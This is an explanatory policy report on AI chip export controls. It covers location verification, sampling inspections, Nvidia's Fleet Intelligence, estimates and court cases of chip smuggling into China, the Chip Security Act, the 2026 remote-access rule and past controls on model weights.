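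In this example, inspections would match the timing system's $105 only if a visit cost about $2,100. The timing system's advantage would shrink if smugglers copied keys, because a site with copied keys would keep answering and the regulator would have no reason to send an inspector.

CSET and Avellar both recommend combining methods. CSET considers physical inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up leads. Avellar would check timing first and turn to video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

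### Inspecting a sample

Inspection has a long history in the chip trade. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies sent employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, a practice it calls expensive and open to abuse. Inspectors could not do this for all of the millions of AI chips produced each year, but checking a random sample can be enough.

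Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips registered at a site is missing. An inspector picks one entry from the register at random and looks for that chip. The chance that it is there is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* chips picked in this way are all there is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 random checks have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is almost the same at a site with 2,000 chips as at one with 100,000. The number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ *f*, where *f* is the fraction of chips missing. Finding a 1% loss therefore takes about 300 checks, and finding a loss of one chip in a thousand takes about 3,000.

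A safety agreement needs to detect the loss of about 8,000 H100s, which is enough for a year-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If all 8,000 disappeared from one site of 100,000 chips, the missing share, *f*, would be 8%, and 36 checks would probably reveal the loss. If the owner took them in small lots from many sites holding a million chips in total, *f* would be 0.8%, and inspectors would need 373 checks spread over all the sites for the same chance of detecting the loss.

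The formula assumes that each check is independent. AI chips usually come eight to a server, and a smuggler is likely to move whole servers, so finding all eight chips in one server is closer to one check than to eight. The inspector also has to choose which entries to check, preferably after arriving, because an operator would choose chips that were present.

Sampling can fail if the operator knows about a visit in advance. An operator who has sold 5% of the chips and has a week's notice can borrow replacements from another site. On the day of the visit *f* is then zero, so no number of checks will find a missing chip. Inspectors can make borrowing harder by giving short notice, and riskier by visiting the owner's other sites at the same time. They can also detect borrowed chips by comparing each chip's identity with the register.

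That comparison works only if the operator can't fake the identity. An operator could put the serial numbers of the missing H100s on older or broken cards, and an inspector who read the labels would find every number. If the inspector detects only a share *d* of such substitutions, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *df*)ⁿ. With 5% missing and half the swaps going unnoticed, 59 checks give a 78% chance instead of 95%, and reaching 95% again takes 119 checks. The inspector can address this by having each sampled chip sign a random number on the spot, as in the timing method. This could be done with a laptop, but the operator would have to switch the chips on and allow the connection.

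A visit also confirms the chips' location only for that day. The operator could move them out the next morning, which is another reason to use visits alongside a method that can run continuously.

Avellar considers three candidates to carry out the visits: BIS, the exporting company, and independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would be enough. The report therefore favours methods that private companies can run and that don't need many more government staff. It adds that export control would be a chance to test checks that a later international AI agreement could use.

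### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, runs the largest location-checking scheme now in use on them. It announced the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The tool's first purpose was to let customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres, but it could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters at the time, but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

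Nvidia's software is free and open source. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, lists three functions from a company blog post of May 2026: the software shows customers where their GPUs are around the world, monitors the health of the machines, and uses cryptography to check the GPUs' integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software establishes location using telemetry (data that servers send about their own condition) and the delay in communications. The method therefore has at least something in common with ping-based verification.

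On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also keep inspecting chips at customers' sites after delivery.

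Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, named the chip generations it covers, or said what will happen to a company that refuses. Even if each of the 100,000 GPUs covered so far were as powerful as three H100s, together they would amount to only about 1.5% of the computing power in Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025, and the world's stock has grown a great deal since then.

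The effect on smuggling will depend largely on who controls the measurements. A neocloud that runs the software honestly can show an auditor where its chips are, but one that has sold half its chips will want to leave those off the tool's list. It would be caught only if Nvidia or BIS compared the list with the sales records and asked about the difference. If the customer also controls the computer that does the timing, the tool is closer to CSET's inventory management category, which failed on security, than to its ping-based category. The requirement would also miss chips that a server manufacturer or distributor diverted before they reached a cloud company.

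Customers have a reason to cooperate with location checks if doing so helps them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would readily promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He called the new American rules in general "another hurdle" for honest buyers.

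The scheme covers the wrong companies for checking safety rules. The requirement applies to non-American neoclouds, which matter to an agency looking for smuggled chips, but not to the American companies that own most of the world's AI chips or the American developers who rent from them. Nvidia could presumably extend the software to American customers without much technical trouble, but Google's own chips would need a separate system.

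### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, before the announcement, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A year earlier, Tech Policy Press had argued more broadly that tracking chips in real time was not feasible at scale, because they sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. It added that interpreting the data would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation.

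Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account of the industry's view. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. Foster is therefore the only source for this account, and he has an interest in passing the bill. The CAIS Action Fund also states that Nvidia agrees it can verify location in software, but it is campaigning for the same bill and has a similar interest.

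Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account more believable. The company now requires some customers to use a location tool, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the tool couldn't work. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than the company had a year before, telling the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

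Independent work also suggests that location checks are feasible, at least for the modest aim of showing that a chip is outside China. IAPS illustrated its proposal with a case study of Japan and China that used real internet timings. A separate briefing, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, drew on interviews with seven professors and judged a delay-based system practical, though the professors did not necessarily share its conclusions. The limit on signal speed is not in dispute, and H100s already have the keys they would need to sign a challenge. The objection from Tech Policy Press applies mainly to finding out who controls a chip and why, which the timing method isn't designed to do.

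Location checks are better described as untested than as infeasible. The IAPS case study used internet timings, Tee and Happel tested a small number of GPUs, and Nvidia's 100,000 GPUs belong to customers who have so far chosen to install the software. None of these was a trial in which outsiders timed the replies of a large fleet while its owner tried to deceive them. Such a trial would show how often chips that are where their owners say they are fail to reply in time, and how much it costs to extract a key. The failure rate would matter most to export officials, who have to decide how many alarms they can investigate. For a safety agreement between states, the cost of extracting a key is more important, because a government hiding a cluster could spend far more on breaking into chips than a smuggler could.

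## Chip smuggling and the American rules against it

Smugglers have kept supplying China with advanced AI chips despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. That would be enough for about 80 simultaneous year-long training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. More than half of the estimated total represents shipments that no investigator or reporter has identified.

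### Estimating what nobody caught

Two estimates of chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025 give similar numbers but in different units. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, building on a CNAS estimate for 2024 alone. Epoch AI estimated 466,000 physical chips, which it converts to 663,000 H100-equivalents because it thinks many of them were newer and faster than the H100.

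| Estimate | Physical chips, 2024 | Physical chips, 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | About 140,000 | None given | None given |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

CNAS used evidence about the sellers. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of these chips, so dealers advertise, and reporters can count the dealers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

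Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who made the CNAS estimate, multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold in a year. They put the first number at roughly 38 to 150 and the second at 204 to 12,000. Both ranges are lopsided, so the geometric mean is a better midpoint than the ordinary average. It gives

75 dealers × 1,565 chips ≈ 117,000 chips,

which is not far from the published 140,000. The CNAS range runs from 20,000 to 800,000, mainly because nobody knows how much a typical dealer sells.

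Epoch AI repeated this calculation but also accounted for chips that buyers bring in without a dealer and for the larger dealers of 2025, one of which reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years.

Epoch AI then made a second estimate by looking at how chips leave the lawful supply chain. It collected a dozen alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, prosecutors allege that people at the American server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

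A simplified version of the model shows how it gets from known cases to a total. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, so take three-quarters. Suppose that half of the missing Megaspeed chips did too, along with all 30,000 H100-equivalents from the smaller cases. Epoch AI then takes off about a fifth for allegations that are false or exaggerated, and assumes that a quarter of all smuggling has come to light:

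(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

The full model runs this kind of calculation many times with different values and produces a median of 530,000. Epoch AI combines that with the dealer estimate to reach 660,000.

The detection rate matters most here and has the least evidence behind it. With the same cases, a rate of 10% would imply about 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 80% about 190,000. Epoch AI bases its 25% rate partly on its estimates that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It argues that investigators find a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the rate is still a guess based on figures for other crimes. The two methods roughly agree, but this offers little reassurance because their ranges are so wide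 that they were unlikely to disagree.

The list of known cases may also count some chips twice. In April 2026 Epoch AI believed that the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involved different companies. But on 8 December prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in those servers, the total from known cases is too high. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

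### Routes into China

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a Washington research group that works from public records, describes three routes by which restricted chips reach China. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes buy the chips directly. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. They bought them through suppliers without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

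The second route runs through other Asian countries. Trade data show that 50 shipments of restricted GPUs passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each.

The third is ownership that outsiders can't easily trace. Kondi's example is again Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that it has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. This is weaker evidence than the other two because it gives a reason to suspect a buyer but doesn't show that any chips reached China.

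The chips C4ADS could trace were worth about $15 million, less than 1% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips that the records mention by name, and the university purchases cover about six months. Customs and procurement records seem to be a good source on how smuggling works but a poor measure of its scale, because a large smuggler has a strong incentive to keep the word "Nvidia" off the paperwork.

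### One case from purchase to delivery

Court documents from Texas, which The Wire China described, show how one large purchase worked. In October 2024 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, used his shell company, Hao Global, to buy 60 circuit boards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. Each board can hold eight H100s. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American user, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

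A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina in November and took them to New York. From there the boards flew to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without being stopped at any point.

The second, larger order was for 300 boards with 800 H100s and 1,600 of the newer H200s, for $55.6 million. A Hong Kong logistics company sent Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. This time he claimed the user was an AI company in Thailand. When Hsu tried to export the first 32 boards through Atlanta in February 2025, BIS agents detained them.

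The ring then turned to warehouses around New York. Investigators allege that workers there covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist, and sent the chips to Canada as "adapters". In May 2025 somebody tipped off the authorities about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought a thief had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled. Agents were waiting when the smugglers came with three lorries to collect the chips.

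Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the ring exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Covering Katy, a Texas news site, reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. Two other men have pleaded not guilty. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and the court documents don't suggest that Lenovo took part.

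The scheme involved about 7,000 chips, close to the 8,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like this were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier development requires, though the chips might go to research institutes or military users. So a scheme of this size could matter to a safety agreement that relied on a compute threshold, even if it matters little to the race between American and Chinese companies.

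Other cases range widely in size. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida prosecutors accused two men of using a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 of the older A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The Supermicro case is far larger, and one of the company's co-founders is a defendant. Prosecutors have specifically alleged that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and they believe that most of the $2.5 billion of servers ended up there.

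They also allege that the defendants in that case fooled American inspectors by showing them non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China (*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). If that is true, the inspectors checked that the boxes were there but not that they held real chips. They could have discovered the deception at once by having a few of the chips sign a random number, because a replica has no key to sign with.

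### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

BIS intercepted one of Hsu's shipments and ran the undercover operation that ended the scheme. But the operation began with a tip, and by then dozens of boards had already shipped. Grunewald, who favours a bill that would reward people who report violations, told The Wire China that the informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart".

The Wire China reports a steady exodus of employees from BIS since the start of 2025, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration forced out two officials who had worked on limiting China's technological progress. Even the $450 million that the administration has requested for the agency for 2027 is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. BIS also has to license and police exports unrelated to AI, so only part of that money will go to visits to foreign data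 centres.

Kondi wants BIS to work with governments in the region and to check on users properly after a sale. Heim warns against expecting too much from any budget, since stopping all smuggling would cost more than it was worth. An export-control agency can tolerate some smuggling because its aim is to keep China's total computing power down, and every shipment it stops helps. A safety regulator can tolerate less, because one undetected shipment of 8,000 chips might be enough to break an agreement.

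### Huang's denial and his testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that its chips were not being smuggled. In May 2025 he said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, recalls two of his arguments: that a new Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, and that customers monitor themselves carefully.

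On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed, with regret, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He described the supply chain as complicated and vast, with leaks along the way.

The court records make Huang's denial look doubtful. He made it during the two months when prosecutors allege $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China, and in the same month that BIS seized the chips in New Jersey. The weight of a full system was little obstacle, since Hsu's first 60 boards had gone by courier. American newspapers had been reporting on the trade since 2024.

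None of this proves that Huang knew the denial was false. In his written statement for the hearing, he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In March, two senators had already asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026).

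Nvidia's accounts show how little a seller's ordinary records can reveal about where its chips are. Caro notes that in Nvidia's 2025 financial year, 18% of its revenue ($23.7 billion) came from customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but less than 2% came from goods shipped there. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. This is common and lawful, but a chip registry that relied on invoices would list billions of dollars' worth of chips in the wrong country.

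### The Chip Security Act

The main bill in Congress against chip smuggling is the Chip Security Act, which members introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

The bill defines covered chips using the existing export-control list. It covers the advanced chips in category 3A090 and the computers and other products containing them in category 4A090. It applies when someone exports or re-exports these products, or transfers them within a foreign country.

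Before that happens, each product would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The mechanism need not be built into the chip, because the committee text also allows physical measures, such as periodic audits at the approved destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company assurances, and ping-based location checks as the main options. Rehman points out that one option would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose it.

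That choice would largely determine whether the law worked. Inspections and ping-based checks were the two methods that met all of CSET's criteria. A company's own assurance is only as reliable as the company giving it, and Hsu twice gave Lenovo false assurances. Even inspections could be weak under this text. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to prepare.

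The committee text also gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Rehman suspects that the change is due to pressure from the chip industry. The extra six months could matter a great deal because the market is growing fast. If the world's stock of AI chips triples in the year after the bill becomes law, more than 60% of that year's new chips will come in the second half. Most of the year's new chips would then need a mechanism when exported under the 180-day deadline, but none would under the one-year deadline.

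Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its approved location, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism or tried to. A failed location check would presumably count if it led the exporter to believe that the chip had moved. These reports would give BIS leads that it now gets mostly from informants and its own investigations, although an exporter who took part in a diversion would be unlikely to report it.

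Another clause would let the Commerce Department keep a registry of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current user, and require exporters to supply the information. But the clause is optional, and an agency that is losing staff may well not use it.

The bill bars any reading that would require a kill switch, so a chip that failed its check would keep working while BIS investigated. Smuggled chips in China, where American investigators can't go, might keep running for the rest of their useful lives.

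Hsu's first purchase shows the largest gap. Lenovo thought it was selling to an American company for use in the United States, so the sale would not have triggered the requirement. The export came later, under Hsu's control. If the Commerce Department had chosen inspections, it would have had no approved foreign destination to inspect. Ping-based checks could have caught the diversion, but only if Nvidia had also put the software on the chips it sold in the United States. That would probably be easier for Nvidia than maintaining two versions, but the bill doesn't require it.

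By 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include them, and Congress was on course to pass the package within days. The U.S. House of Representatives had released the full text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. The chip bill was not yet law, and Congress could still remove it, as it had removed a different chip bill from the 2025 defence package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

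The final wording could also differ from the committee text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former White House official who said negotiators had softened one of the companion bills, on chipmaking equipment. The defence bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips.

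### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The last of those provisions would write into law what BIS had begun doing a few weeks earlier. A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can rent one in Singapore. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimates because American rules generally allowed them when it made the estimates. At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were renting chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (his full opening statement is in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

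BIS released an interim final rule on the subject on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments. In its press release, BIS calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence" chips and states that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. According to Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses in its chip controls. For a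 single chip, it is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 16,000, and the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

By the standards of frontier training, 750 H100s is a small number. At 40% of capacity, they would need more than a year for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years for 10²⁶. They could still pass the lower threshold of 10²³ operations that the 2023 executive order set for biological models in less than four days.

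The limit applies to a data centre, or to several that share work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. It seems less effective against a customer who spreads work across unconnected operators. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten such operators would have 7,000 chips, while each operator stayed under the limit. Training one model on all of them would be awkward, but the company could run many copies of a finished model without that difficulty.

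The rule also applies to chips after their first sale. A data centre that bought chips for local customers may need a licence if it later wants to rent more than the limit to Chinese companies. This requirement applies to whoever has the chips by then, even if that company took no part in the original export. A foreign server maker also cannot avoid the rule because the American chips are only a small part of the finished machine, as it sometimes could under the general re-export rules.

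Data centres that already served such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

A separate part of the rule addresses smuggling in the ordinary sense. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips may be diverted from there. A sale to a customer in Thailand, as in Hsu's story, would now require a licence application and not just answers to Lenovo's questions. Malaysia is the only one of the three transit countries in Kondi's trade data that is among the five, though the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for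 several larger groups of countries.

Sales in the five countries to companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need this licence. In exchange, the supplier, rather than the company that runs the data centre, has to report any export, re-export or transfer of the chips. The same rule repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on model weights.

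The rule will also push data-centre operators to monitor their customers, even if no one audits them. To know whether it needs a licence, an operator must find out who ultimately owns each tenant and add up the chips that Chinese-owned tenants use. Morrison Foerster advises companies to review their customer checks, and suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they provide to these customers separate. A Chinese company could still hide by renting through a local intermediary, and an operator that didn't know who owned the intermediary could misjudge whether it needs a licence.

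### What a safety regulator could learn from these rules

Cloud companies' records of their tenants may be the most useful thing a safety regulator could take from export control, since a registry of chip owners would miss developers who rent. To comply with the remote access rule, a cloud company has to know which tenants are using a large block of computing, at least if they may be Chinese. A safety regulator could ask for the same information about every tenant above a certain size, and the companies would already have the staff and software to collect it.

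Under the rules as they stand, the regulator would learn much more about some developers than others. Suppose three companies each train a model on 10,000 H100s for most of a year, long enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The first is American and uses a data centre in Ohio. It has exported nothing and has no Chinese owner, so neither the Chip Security Act nor the remote access rule would create any record of its chips or its training run.

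The second company is also American but rents its chips from an American cloud provider in Malaysia. The supplier's report to BIS should identify the cloud provider, and the Act's security mechanism might confirm that the chips were still in Malaysia, but neither would have to identify the developer.

The third developer is a Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore. Its 10,000 chips are more than 13 times the limit, so sending them there for its use would require a licence, and BIS could ask who the customer was and refuse the licence. If BIS approved it, BIS would know the developer's name and roughly how much computing power it had. BIS wouldn't know what the company was training or whether anyone had tested the model, but it would know more than it could learn about the developer in Ohio under these rules.

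## Export controls on model weights and code

The rules on chips don't cover the files that training produces. A company that trains a model in Ohio could send the weights abroad over an ordinary internet connection, where customs officers wouldn't see them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. A government can still require a licence for the transfer, and in January 2025 the United States wrote a rule requiring one.

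### What counts as exporting a file

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, a company exports a controlled file whenever it sends the file out of the country, whether by upload, by email or on a traveler's laptop. This includes transfers between the company's own computers. If an American developer copies its weights to its own server in Dublin to serve European customers faster, it has exported them to Ireland.

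The regulations generally exempt files that stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, provided that nobody deliberately stores them in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. This exemption is useful for backups but not much use for a working copy, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

Under US law, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't cover permanent residents, but it does cover people on work visas, and AI companies employ many of them.

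Answering queries from abroad is different from exporting weights. A customer in Brazil who queries a model in Ohio receives text, while the weights stay in Ohio. BIS took a similar view of cloud computing in a 2009 advisory opinion, which treated supplying computing capacity as a service, not an export. The distinction also makes practical sense, because a developer can refuse a request or close an account but has no such control over someone who has the weights and can remove the model's safeguards. The answers can still be harmful, however, and a rival can collect them to train its own model.

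### Category 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first export control on model weights. It added item 4E091 to the control list, which covered the values a model learns in training if the training took at least 10²⁶ operations and the developer had not published the weights. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

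BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

Sending these weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them for everywhere else. Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 could store weights without a licence at their sites in most other countries, if those sites met security conditions. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips. A French developer that used Nvidia chips in France would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company.

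BIS exempted employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries from the deemed-export requirement, so a Chinese engineer at an American developer could have kept working with the weights.

The threshold was also meant to rise as open-weight models improved:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations needed to match the best open-weight model.

If somebody published a model as good as one that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need no licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than a free one.

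The word "needed" is ambiguous because developers differ in efficiency. If the open model's developer had used a clever method to train it with only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, one could argue that this was the number needed. The threshold would then stay at 10²⁶, and American companies would have to seek licences for closed models that were worse than the freely available open model.

BIS also let companies train published weights further and keep the result closed without a licence. The extra training could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was greater. In the example above, a quarter of 4 × 10²⁶ is 10²⁶, so a company could do as much extra training as the basic threshold allowed for an entire model.

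Data centres storing model weights abroad had to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.

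The weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. Stricter rules applied to any connection fast enough for someone to extract the whole file within six months. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

A chatbot might send each user 200 bytes of text per second, so about 300 simultaneous conversations would exceed the limit. Any busy commercial service would therefore have had to restrict access to a narrow interface that the operator had checked for ways to leak the weights. This part of the rule would clearly be useful in safety regulation, because a stolen model is dangerous whether the thief is in China or the United States. However, the conditions applied only to sites abroad, and most leading developers keep their weights in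 the United States.

### Withdrawal, and the powers that remain

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, with an extra eight months for the security conditions. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The announcement did not mention weights. The administration dropped the control on weights, still untested, along with an unpopular rule about chips.

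For the next year and a half, BIS neither enforced the rule nor formally repealed it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally repealed the original rule in November, as Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

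The law behind the rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is still in force. It lets the Commerce Department add items to the control list and require licences for them, and it exempts such rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. A later administration could therefore bring back a control on weights quickly. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in 2022 when it first restricted Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China.

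### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had offered to very few customers because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software.

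The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

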